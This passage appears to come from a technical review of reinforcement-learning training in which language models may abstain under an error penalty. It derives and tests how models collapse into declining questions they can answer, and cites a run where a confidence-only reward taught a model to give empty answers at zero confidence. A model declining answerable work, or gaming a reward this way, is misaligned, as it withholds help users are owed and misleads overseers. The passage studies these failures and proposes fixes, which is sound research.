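Their simulations use a penalty of 4.5, which puts break-even accuracy at 82%. The model has a 90% success rate on half of the problems and a 20% success rate on the other half. The expected scores for answering are:

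- easy problem: 5.5 × 0.9 − 4.5 = +0.45
- hard problem: 5.5 × 0.2 − 4.5 = −3.4
- average: −1.475

The best policy answers only the easy problems and earns 0.225 per problem overall. But suppose the model can't tell easy problems from hard ones and can only adjust how readily it answers in general. Each update then combines both kinds, and the loss on a hard problem is more than seven times the gain on an easy one. The model answers less and less readily, and eventually stops answering even the easy problems, which it would have got right nine times out of ten.

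The simulated models were less limited because they received a signal that partly separated easy problems from hard ones. Even with the strongest signal tested, the trained model was more likely to abstain than answer on every problem, while the best policy would have answered 46.9% of them.

### The factor that both forces share

Che and colleagues write the probability of answering as

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

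where v is the log-odds of answering. A value of 0 means a 50% answer rate, 2 means 88%, and −2.2 means 10%. Training adjusts v, and the probability follows.

Let m be the average score of an answer, here −1.475. Abstaining earns 0, so the average reward is σ(v) × m. Its derivative with respect to v, which is the push that the reward exerts, is

σ′(v) × m, with σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

The KL penalty compares the current answer rate σ(v) with the reference model's answer rate σ(v₀):

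KL = σ(v) log[σ(v)/σ(v₀)] + (1 − σ(v)) log[(1 − σ(v))/(1 − σ(v₀))]

Differentiating this with respect to the answer rate gives v − v₀, the change in log-odds since the start. Differentiating with respect to v multiplies that by σ′(v) again. With a KL coefficient of β, the total force on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The same factor therefore multiplies the reward's push and the penalty's pull. The table shows both for a model that answered 88% of problems before training, using a KL coefficient of 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

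| Answer rate | Factor σ′(v) | Push toward abstaining | KL pull toward answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.369 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |

The push and the pull both shrink almost to zero as answering becomes rare. The pull shrinks more slowly because v keeps moving away from v₀, so the ratio of pull to push rises from 5% in the top row to 24% in the bottom row. The two balance only when v has fallen by 1.475/0.04, or about 37. By then the model answers less than once in a quadrillion responses. Balancing them at a 50% answer rate would require a KL coefficient of 0.74, far above the usual range.

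The penalty fails to stop the collapse because its pull grows too slowly as the answer rate falls. The shared factor alone doesn't explain this failure, since it cancels out of the balance between the reward and the penalty, but it does make the collapse hard to undo. If a developer changed the reward to favor answering, the new push toward answering would be about 250 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.1% than at 50%.

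For the model in the table, never answering scores much better than the starting policy under the full training objective. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.12), or 2.12, so a coefficient of 0.04 gives a penalty of only 0.085 points, while never answering avoids the 1.30 points per problem that the starting model was losing. The coefficient would have to exceed 0.61 for the starting policy to score better. Che and colleagues get lower thresholds when they fit their model to results from a public leaderboard: 0.116 for a starting answer rate of 88%, and 0.041 for 99.9%. The starting policy would therefore score better than total abstention only if the coefficient were at the very top of the usual range and the model almost never abstained.

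*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already pointed out that the reward gradient for an action always contains the probability of taking that action. Che and colleagues then showed that the KL penalty has the same weakness. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, has it too. Its pull is also proportional to σ′(v), and with a weight of 0.01 it wouldn't balance the push in this example until v reached about −147.

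With full responses, the KL penalty can even favor abstaining, because it penalizes changes in how the model writes its answers only when the model answers. Suppose training has changed the answers so much that each adds 10 to the KL divergence, while the wording of abstentions hasn't changed. A coefficient of 0.04 then subtracts 0.4 points from every answer, which nearly cancels the 0.45 points the model gets from an easy problem. This effect was negligible in Che and colleagues' simulations, where answers changed little, but it could matter when training teaches a model to reason differently.

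### Three conditions for collapse

The theory predicts collapse only when three conditions hold together.

**Answering everything loses points on average.** In the example, the average success rate is 55%, below the break-even accuracy of 82%. If λ were 1, break-even would be 50%, answering everything would earn an average of +0.1 per problem, and the shared push would be toward answering. Losing points on average is necessary for collapse but not sufficient, as Wei and colleagues' run with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining showed.

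This condition may often hold on hard factual questions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark gives a penalty of 1 for each error, and when it appeared in 2025, only three of the more than 36 leading models tested scored above zero. A negative score doesn't quite establish that the condition holds, because nobody knows how the models would have done on the questions they declined.

In the theory, the model computes v for each problem by multiplying a bounded signal, between 0 and 1, by a learned weight and adding a bias that is the same for every problem. When the bias falls, v falls on every problem. The signal can offset this drop on easy problems only if its weight grows large enough, but the weight grows no faster than the logarithm of training time. If the signal is unbounded, it is always large enough on some problems for the model to answer them. In the simulations, a model with an unbounded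 signal recovered the best possible score.

During training, abstaining is an action the model chooses in place of answering, so a model that abstains more answers less. Che and colleagues propose a repair, covered in the next section, that removes this choice from training and has the model report its confidence instead.

The second condition explains why separate parameters for each problem would prevent the collapse. Each easy problem would have its own v, and the only reward affecting that v would be the problem's own +0.45. The reward and the KL penalty balance where v = v₀ + m/β. With β = 0.04 and v₀ = 2, v is about 13 for an easy problem and −83 for a hard one, so the model would almost always answer the easy problem and almost never answer the hard one. In a simulation with separate parameters, the answer rate was 25.9%, the best possible rate for that version of the problem. The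 KL penalty does no harm there, and a small coefficient is enough.

However, even with separate parameters for each problem, the model would still stop attempting the problems with a 20% success rate, including any it could have learned to solve with practice. It also couldn't transfer skills between problems, which is why no useful language model works this way.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much real models share between problems with opposite correct verdicts. They tested four models before reinforcement learning, on judging whether programs were buggy or whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They computed how far an update on problems with one correct verdict would move the verdict on problems with the opposite one, and divided this by the update's effect on other problems of the same kind. A ratio of 0 would mean that the two kinds were independent, and a ratio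 of 1 that an update moved both alike. The four ratios were 0.89, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03.

A shared bias would produce this result. However, the verdicts weren't abstentions, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the models to begin their answers with one of two fixed verdicts, which might have encouraged such a bias. The result supports the assumption that updates spread between problems, but the researchers didn't test whether the signal that separates the problems is bounded.

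### Why the training curve looks healthy

We can work out how the collapse unfolds in the version with only a shared bias. The table leaves out the KL penalty. Training time is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | Answer rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | −1.30 |
| 10 | 30% | −0.45 |
| 100 | 0.8% | −0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | −0.001 |

Once answers are rare, σ′(v) is almost equal to the answer rate P. The bias then falls at a rate of 1.475 × P, so P falls at a rate of 1.475 × P². The solution is P ≈ 1/(1.475t), where t is training time, so the mean reward, −1.475 × P, is about −1/t. Each tenfold drop in the answer rate therefore takes about ten times as long as the previous one.

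Che and colleagues prove a similar law for the full version, with the signal and the KL penalty. Up to constant factors, the mean reward's distance from zero shrinks at least as fast as 1/t and at most log² t times faster. The proof needs several further conditions, which a developer can check from the training logs, and it covers only the period before the model starts to recover.

The mean reward climbs quickly and then levels off just below zero, much like the reward curve of a model that has nearly finished learning. Here it ends 0.225 points below what the best policy would earn, but the curve doesn't show that maximum. A developer would also have to plot the answer rate to detect the collapse.

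Che and colleagues simulated how much practice the model loses, in a setup where answering could raise the average success rate as high as 95%. By a training time of about 10,000, the model had practiced only as much as a model that always answers would by time 12.4. Its average success rate had risen by 0.5 percentage points, but it needed to rise by 27 to break even. Real models can improve much faster, so these figures are a poor guide to any particular run. But when the answer rate falls like 1/t, each tenfold increase in training time adds only the same small amount of practice.

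The collapse isn't permanent in this theory. The weight on the signal slowly grows, so a larger share of the few remaining answers goes to easy problems, and eventually answering earns a positive average score. In the main simulation, this happened at a training time of about 11,500. Abstaining remained the model's most likely response to every problem until between 30,000 and 50,000. With a stronger or weaker signal, that recovery hadn't happened by 10 million.

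The logic-puzzle model trained at λ = 10 might have recovered in this way, but its success rate was also rising, and the main version of the theory assumes fixed success rates.

### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual KL penalty averages over responses from the model in training, so answers contribute little to it if that model almost never answers. The reverse KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, and 88% of those are answers. This penalty therefore grows without limit as the model in training makes those answers less and less likely.

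For the yes-or-no decision, the pull from the reverse KL is

β × (σ(v₀) − σ(v))

This pull does not contain σ′(v). With a coefficient of 0.04 and an answer rate of 0.1%, it is 0.035, more than 20 times the push toward abstaining in the first table. The pull and the push balance at an answer rate of about 2.4%, where about 18% of groups of eight would still contain at least one answer.

But the reverse KL wouldn't bring back normal answering. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns models that settle on one way of solving problems, proves an upper limit on the share of responses outside the highest-reward strategy. In this example, that strategy is abstaining and the limit is 0.88 × β/1.475, where β is the KL coefficient. This is also 2.4% for a coefficient of 0.04, and only 0.06% for 0.001.

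*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the reverse KL kept several styles of solution, while models trained with the usual penalty kept only one. (The paper calls the reverse KL "forward", since the field has no settled naming convention.) The reverse-KL models also did better, both with one attempt and with several. This is evidence that the direction of the KL matters in real training, though the experiments tested variety among answers, not the decision to answer.

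Che and colleagues say that standard training doesn't use the reverse KL. In practice this depends on the code. GRPO usually estimates the penalty from sampled responses with a formula called K3:

K3 = w − 1 − log w

where w is the reference model's probability for what was sampled, divided by the current model's. Its average equals the usual KL. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) points out that GRPO puts K3 directly into the training loss, which gives a biased gradient. According to the derivation in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the average gradient is that of the reverse KL. Some software corrects this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the training library verl that keeps the value of K3 but restores the gradient of the usual KL.

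Some GRPO runs may therefore have had the more protective penalty by accident, but it would have helped them little. With a coefficient of 0.001, an answer rate near 0.06% looks the same as complete collapse on a test of a few hundred problems. Nearly all of the penalty's pull also comes from the rare occasions when the model samples an answer, which would happen about once every three batches with 64 problems per batch and eight responses per problem. The value of w for that answer would be around 1,500, and a cap on gradient size, which many training runs use, could remove most of its effect.

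### How GRPO changes the penalty

The analysis so far assumes that training uses the rewards at their full size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes which problems it is worth answering. Consider a group with one answer and G − 1 abstentions, and let r be the reward for the answer. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = +√(G − 1) if r is positive, −√(G − 1) if r is negative

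In a group of eight, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 100. On average, training therefore favors answering whenever the success rate is above 50%. A developer who chose λ = 4.5 to make the model answer only when its success rate is above 82% would effectively be training it with λ = 1.

This effect is stronger than the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, which concerned groups with no correct answer. Here the division also makes the gain for one correct answer the same size as the loss for one wrong answer in a separate group.

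The effect weakens as groups contain more answers, but it never disappears in small groups. The table gives the success rate at which training stops favoring abstention for groups of eight and λ = 4.5, assuming that answers are independent.

| Answers in the group | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 61% | 82% |
| 4 | 69% | 82% |
| 7 | 71% | 82% |

With groups of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes in a study of other kinds of reward. Break-even is then 50% at every answer rate.

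For penalties above 1, the division makes the model answer problems where declining has the higher expected reward. Che and colleagues work out what would happen with large groups and separate parameters for each problem. At λ = 4.5, the model would always answer problems with a success rate above 82% and never answer those below 50%. In between, it would settle at roughly one answer per group, so doubling the group size would roughly halve the answer rate.

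When the reward implies a break-even accuracy below 50%, the division raises it. For Zhang and colleagues' search agents, break-even accuracy rose from 5% to about 35% in groups of 16 with two attempts, and to 50% in groups with one.

In Che and colleagues' mixture of easy and hard problems, the division would stop the collapse partway. The average success rate is 55%, so groups with a single answer favor answering overall. With only a shared bias and groups of eight, the model's answer rate should settle at about 22%. This is still a poor result, because the model would answer easy and hard problems equally often and lose 0.32 points per problem. If 60% of the problems were hard instead of 50%, the average success rate would be 48% and the answer rate would keep falling toward zero.

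The division also changes the speed of a collapse. For large groups and rewards of 1 and 0, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) on improvements at a success rate of p. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so GRPO strengthens updates where one outcome is rare. It has a similar effect under the ternary reward when answers are rare. While groups still contain several answers, the push toward abstaining shrinks with the square root of the answer rate, so the mean reward approaches zero faster, like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

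Raising the penalty matters less in that phase. On problems with a 30% success rate, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the ordinary push 87 times as strong. Che and colleagues calculate that the push only doubles with the division and groups of 256.

### Why resampling doesn't help

Once abstention dominates, most groups are uniform and contribute no reward signal. Some training methods, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative, but only by sampling more responses.

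Suppose the answer rate is 0.1% and a batch needs 64 groups of eight. About 99.2% of groups contain only abstentions, so filling the batch takes roughly 8,000 groups. Without the filter, those 8,000 groups would have produced 125 ordinary updates. Either way, the model learns from the same 64 or so groups, but the filter combines their effect into one large update instead of spreading it over 125 small ones.

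If those groups push the model toward abstaining on average, the large update moves it as far as the small ones combined. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push from the reward, per sampled response, is the same with and without the filter. The proof holds for any group size, penalty or mixture of problems, but only for filters that discard only groups with no learning signal. A filter that also removed some mixed groups could change the direction of training.

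The filter further weakens the KL penalty. Training applies the penalty once per update, and in this example the filtered run makes one update for every 125 in the unfiltered run, given the same amount of sampling. (DAPO as published has no KL penalty.) Real systems also limit how many groups they sample for a batch, so a filtered run may stall when answers become too rare.

### What the proofs don't cover

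The law for the mean reward describes a simple gate in front of a fixed answering ability. Che and colleagues extend it to models that write full responses and can improve their answers, but the extension requires separate parameters for the content of answers and the content of abstentions, as well as a bias that changes only the decision to answer.

An ordinary transformer has neither. The same weights produce its answers, its abstentions and the choice between them. A collapsed model still abstains often, and the KL penalty on the wording of those abstentions doesn't fade. When training corrects that wording, it also changes weights that affect answering. The theory doesn't determine whether this would help the model recover or hold it back. Che and colleagues' experiments, described in the next section, show collapse in ordinary transformers, but the proof doesn't cover these models.

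The theory also does not cover a model that can abstain at any point in a response. Many of the models in earlier sections began reasoning and abstained partway through, so they had no single position at which to compute v.

The proofs also leave out several common features of training, including limits on how far one update can change a response's probability and adjustments for response length. The timing is especially uncertain with Adam, a common optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adam can keep updates fairly large as the gradients shrink, so the answer rate need not follow 1/t. This rescaling wouldn't by itself enable the KL penalty to prevent the collapse, because Adam rescales the combined gradient of the penalty and the reward.

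## Testing the theory and training a confidence report instead

To see whether the collapse in their equations also happens in practice, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times and Qwen2.5-7B once on short factual questions. In all four runs, the model nearly stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions it reliably got right. The 7B model recovered on most of those questions, but only after about 6,000 more steps. The researchers also trained versions of both models that had to answer every question and report their confidence separately, and these versions kept answering.

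### Collapse on questions the model could answer

The researchers chose questions from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and PopQA, so that answering everything would lose points. The model started with a success rate of 15–35% on four fifths of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. As in the simulations, the model lost 4.5 points for each error, so break-even accuracy was 82%. An answer to a hard question with a 25% success rate loses 3.1 points on average, and an answer to an easy one with a 95% success rate gains 0.7. Averaged across the whole set, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, while answering only the easy questions gains about 0.15.

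The model had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "decline", and declining ended the response. This let the researchers read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. Training included a KL penalty and compared each reward with the average for the other responses to the same question. It did not divide the difference by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion of the break-even accuracy did not arise.

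The researchers then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs of the 1.5B model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 at the start to at most 0.008 after ten steps. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002.

To check whether the model could still answer these questions, they forced it to answer each one 256 times at several points in training. Between 94% and 97% of the answers were correct throughout. In the three runs, 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions had a success rate whose lower 95% confidence bound was above break-even at every check. The model gave up about 0.7 points each time it declined an easy question, so this was a collapse and not justified caution.

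A poor checker can also cause a collapse by marking correct answers wrong, as in one of the runs by Wei and colleagues. To rule this out, Che and colleagues re-marked 3,600 answers by hand. Their checker had rejected some correct answers, mainly on hard questions, where the true success rate was 30–35% rather than the measured 23%. After this correction, average accuracy on the training mixture was about 46%, still far below 82%.

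### Where the push came from

Each of the three runs had a paired control in which the researchers set the reward advantages on hard questions to zero. They did not change the KL penalty on those questions, the rewards on easy questions or the random numbers used for sampling. In all three controls, the median probability of answering the 500 easy questions was 1.000 at every check.

The control isolates the reward signal from the hard questions as the cause, because the KL penalty and the occasional errors on easy questions were also present in it and did no damage. Since the reward on one set of questions stopped the model from answering another set, the effect must have spread through shared weights. The control doesn't show whether the sharing is a single bias, as in the theory, or a more complicated overlap, because either would produce this result. It also isn't a remedy, because it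 removes the signal that discourages guessing on hard questions.

At the end of training, the researchers measured gradients on a fixed batch of questions. The reward gradient was exactly 0 in all three collapsed runs, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control measured at the same step, the reward gradient had a size of 108. The exact zero presumably means that the batch contained no answers, so every group was uniform. With unlimited sampling, the reward gradient would have been tiny but not zero.

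Che and colleagues tested the theory's more detailed predictions in a simpler experiment. They froze the 1.5B model and trained only a four-parameter rule for deciding when to answer, using answers they had graded in advance. Without division by the standard deviation, the theory predicts that the push toward abstaining shrinks in proportion to the answer rate, a power of 1, and the measured power was 0.95. With division, and several answers per group, the predicted power was 0.5 and the measured power was 0.51. When answers were rarer than one per group, changing the penalty from 4 to 9 made almost no difference, as predicted. These results confirm the arithmetic on real questions, but the four-parameter rule has the theory's assumptions built in, so the full-model runs are better evidence about ordinary training.

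### The 7B model's late recovery

The 7B model was more cautious from the start. When the prompt allowed it to decline, it answered 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without that option. Its median probability of answering the easy questions was about 0.56 before training. In the penalized run, that probability collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. In the paired control, which began from the same starting point, it rose to 0.93 by step 10 and then to 1.000.

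Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the penalized model began to answer again, and the median reached 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65. If the model almost always answered some questions and almost always declined the rest, it was still declining about a third of all questions.

The theory predicts a late recovery of this kind, as the model slowly learns to separate easy questions from hard ones. A single run can't establish that this learning caused the 7B model's recovery, and the 1.5B model showed no recovery within 8,000 steps. A developer who stopped the 7B run at step 6,000 would have had a model that answered almost nothing.

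### Why TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse

Neither Wei and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues saw a collapse when they used ternary rewards. Che and colleagues note that both teams set λ to 1. Break-even accuracy is then already 50%, so GRPO's division can't lower it and make a model answer questions where declining has the higher expected reward. This explains why the division didn't cause extra guessing, but not why the models didn't collapse, since Gao and colleagues' model collapsed with the same λ.

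Their second explanation is more convincing. They suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on questions that came with retrieved documents. In *TruthRL*, models trained with the binary reward answered almost every question, so their scores (correct answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) show roughly what answering everything earns. On CRAG, Llama scored 20.8 and Qwen 8.4 with retrieved documents, but −14.5 and −29.2 without them.

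Che and colleagues also point out that a rising reward can hide a collapse, but this doesn't explain the results in *TruthRL*, where the trained Llama model still answered 76% of CRAG questions when given the retrieved pages.

It remains hard to explain why Wei and colleagues' run with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining didn't collapse. The reason may be that answering everything scored less than half a point below abstaining in that run, compared with about 2.4 points in Che and colleagues' experiment. Short training seems a less likely explanation, because the 1.5B model collapsed in ten steps.

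How the model makes the decision may also matter. Che and colleagues' models decided with their first token, before any reasoning, and a few updates can greatly change the probability of one token. Wei and colleagues' models reasoned first and could decline in their own words, a kind of refusal that Che and colleagues didn't test. The logic-puzzle run at λ = 20 shows that reasoning first doesn't always prevent a collapse, though that run had no KL penalty.

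Che and colleagues used live models only from the Qwen2.5 family and built the training mixtures to meet their own conditions. Their tests therefore show that the mechanism works in real models, but not how often a developer's ordinary data would trigger it.

### Answering everything and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues' repair takes the choice to abstain out of training:

1. The model answers every question.
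2. It also reports a confidence, c, between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct.
3. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence reports.
4. In use, the system shows an answer only if the confidence is above break-even accuracy, and otherwise says "I don't know".

The penalty λ is used only in the last step, so a developer can make the system more cautious without retraining it. Terven and colleagues' selector had the same advantage, but they didn't train the answering model.

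To score the confidence, Che and colleagues use the Brier rule. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

1 − (Y − c)²

A confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. If the success rate is q, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals q, so the best report is the true success rate. The slope with respect to c is 2(q − c). If a model reports 0.9 on a question that it gets right 20% of the time, the slope is −1.4, which pushes the report strongly downward. The slope has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes less confident. The factor that weakened both the reward and the KL penalty came from the probability of answering, which is now always 1.

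In the simulations with the strongest signal, the model using this method answered 44.2% of problems, close to the optimal 46.9%. It reached 97% of the best possible score, while the model with an abstain action scored zero.

The reward has to vary with reported confidence over the whole range. A developer might give every report below the break-even threshold the same score, since they all lead to "I don't know". When Che and colleagues simulated this, the gradient below the threshold disappeared and the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499, just under the threshold of 0.75.

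### Why accuracy needs its own reward

The Brier rule alone can reward a model for getting worse at hard problems. When the reported confidence equals the model's true success rate q, the average reward is 1 − q(1 − q), which is highest when the model is always right or always wrong. A model with a 30% success rate averages 0.79, but it could get 1 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The slope with respect to q is 2q − 1, so below a 50% success rate, any small improvement in accuracy lowers the reward.

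Che and colleagues therefore add α points for each correct answer. With an honest report, the average reward becomes

αq + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + (α − 1)q + q²

and its slope is α − 1 + 2q. If α is above 1, the slope is positive at every success rate.

| Success rate | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
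| 90% | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At α = 1 the reward also rises with accuracy, but the slope is zero at a success rate of zero, which matters for hard problems. For a given confidence c, a correct answer earns α − 1 + 2c more than a wrong one. Suppose a model reports zero confidence in all eight attempts in a group, and one of them is right. With α = 1, all eight responses earn 1 point, so the model learns nothing from the rare success. With α = 2, the correct answer earns 1 point more than the others.

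### Results with the confidence report

Che and colleagues used α = 2 and trained on the same mixture of questions for 8,000 steps, with three runs for the small model and one for the large. The confidence came from a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state after it has read the question. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of that confidence, so lower is better.

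| Model | Answer rate in use | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 47% → 78–81% | 43% → 69% | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| 7B | 42% → 98% | 94% at the end | 0.05 at the end |

The answer rates appear to cover only the easy questions. The 1.5B model's accuracy must also include some hard ones, since it got more than 90% of the easy ones right from the start. Much of its 26-point gain would therefore have come from hard questions, which it could improve on because it kept attempting them. Reporting accuracy on hard questions separately, for both kinds of training, would directly measure how much learning the penalty prevented.

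The evidence about the confidence reports is weaker. A model that is right 69% of the time and reports 0.69 for every question has a Brier score of 0.21. A model that is right 94% of the time and always reports 0.94 has a score of 0.05. If the Brier scores and accuracies cover the same questions, the trained probes did no better than this constant report. The fall in the Brier score could therefore come mostly from better answers rather than better knowledge of which answers are right.

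Che and colleagues see the probe as the main weakness. Before training, it let the 1.5B model answer only 47% of the questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. The 7B probe fitted its calibration data nine times better, but the equivalent figure before training was 42%. The optimizer also mattered. After 3,000 steps with AdamW, the 1.5B model answered about 60% of the questions, with 57% accuracy and no improvement in its Brier score.

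### Confidence in the model's own words

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had already trained a model to write its confidence as a number. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with the answer, and then gave the number. Their reward is the one above with α = 1, apart from a constant. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, using 32 responses per question and no KL penalty.

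Their main training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
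| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Confidence only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Rewarding calibrated confidence as well as correctness greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. In mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% when only correctness was rewarded.

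These results partly address a concern about spoken confidence. A model that writes its confidence has to sample the number, so it can learn to report 0.2 only if it sometimes writes something close to 0.2. The probability of a response therefore affects the gradient again. Che and colleagues argue that this does little harm because models start out overconfident, not stuck at zero. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the trained model used the whole range of confidence values.

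The last row of the table shows the flaw in the Brier rule. In that run, the model already trained for correctness was trained further on the confidence reward alone, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. This made it perfectly calibrated, with zero accuracy. An empty answer with zero confidence is effectively an abstention, and here it earned the highest possible reward every time. When Damani and colleagues applied the confidence reward only to the part of the response after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

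Using the logarithmic score instead can cause the same failure even with a reward for correctness, because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit and can outweigh a correctness reward of 1 point. In a toy task, the model had to predict which of five options would be drawn next, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while with the Brier rule it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. The flaw doesn't always matter in practice, since the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA without collapsing.

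Damani and colleagues used an α of 1, just below what Che and colleagues recommend, and it did no visible harm. Their model started with 40% accuracy on HotpotQA and 56% in mathematics, far from the point where the reward for improvement disappears. A harder test would use problems that a model almost never solves, where a larger α should help.

They also suggest that rewarding abstention can suppress exploration, but their own run with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining shows little sign of this. When they told that model never to abstain, it got 62.1% right, the same as the model with the confidence reward. But the HotpotQA test questions included both relevant paragraphs, so this result may not carry over to harder questions.

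Confidence that is accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions about individual answers. On HotpotQA, the trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On six other question sets, its calibration error was 0.21. A developer who withheld every answer below 82% confidence would still show many wrong answers on unfamiliar questions, or hide many right ones. Damani and colleagues improved accuracy by using the confidence to weight votes among several answers, but they didn't use it to decide when to abstain.

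Requiring the model to answer also doesn't remove the oldest difficulty with hard problems, which is reaching a first correct answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, training can only teach the model to lower its confidence.

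## Break-even accuracy and models that improve in time

A developer who keeps abstention as an action in training needs to know how large a penalty the model can take. Bottman and Oblomkov predict this from the share of the model's answers that are correct before training, p. Answering and abstaining pay equally on average when the break-even accuracy equals p, which gives a critical penalty of

λ* = p/(1 − p)

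They tested the prediction on grade-school problems from GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so its critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. It abstained on 2% of held-out problems. They then trained it for 100 steps at four different penalties.

| Penalty as a multiple of λ* | λ | Break-even accuracy | Runs | Abstention after training |
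|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

The models in the bottom row may have been right to decline a few of the problems that the untrained model solved in all eight attempts, since a model with an 85% chance of solving a problem will solve it eight times in a row 27% of the time. But on any problem the model always solves, declining lowers the score by a full point.

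The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty kept answering because its accuracy passed the new break-even within 40 steps. The two runs at the lowest penalty suggest that most of this rise came from learning rather than from declining hard problems. Those models hardly abstained, yet their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% by step 40 in one run and from 73% to 79% by step 60 in the other. At four times the critical penalty, accuracy also rose, to 80% and 77%, but the models stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, before reaching the 90% they needed to break even.

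The actual boundary for this model therefore lies between penalties of 2.9 and 9.4, above the predicted 2.34. Using the improved accuracy of 79% in the formula gives a critical penalty of 3.8. That may be closer, but nobody has tested a penalty between 2.9 and 9.4.

The formula also concerns the average problem. Training did little to make the model selective. Below the critical penalty, the model kept answering most of the problems on which its success rate was below break-even. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the rest.

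### The rule with a moving success rate

The critical penalty is the penalty at which the two quantities compared in the first section are equal: b, the certain reward for declining, and p × r, the success rate times the reward for a success. The model keeps making attempts if pr/b is above 1. With b = λ and r = 1 + λ, this ratio was 0.94 in the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty and 0.78 in the runs at four times the critical penalty.

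This rule uses the current success rate, which changes during training. While the ratio is below 1, updates make attempts rarer on average, but rewarded successes make the remaining attempts better. To reach break-even from a ratio of 0.94, the success rate has to grow by about 6% of its starting value, compared with 29% from a ratio of 0.78.

Arora and colleagues found a similar boundary in a small neural network that moves through mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to a safe square earned a fixed reward, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. The network initially reached the goal about 20% of the time. When retreating earned 0.1, the network stopped retreating. At 0.2 it still reached some goals but mostly retreated, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. These results fit the rule and show how hard it can be to get a useful mixture of attempts and retreats from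 a fixed reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation shifts this threshold too. Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained without the division, calculate that it would lower the critical ratio from 1 to 0.77 in one of their other tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), adding the division made abstention rates almost identical across confidence targets. A developer using standard GRPO therefore can't rely on λ* without adjusting it.

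### A logic task with a certain payoff

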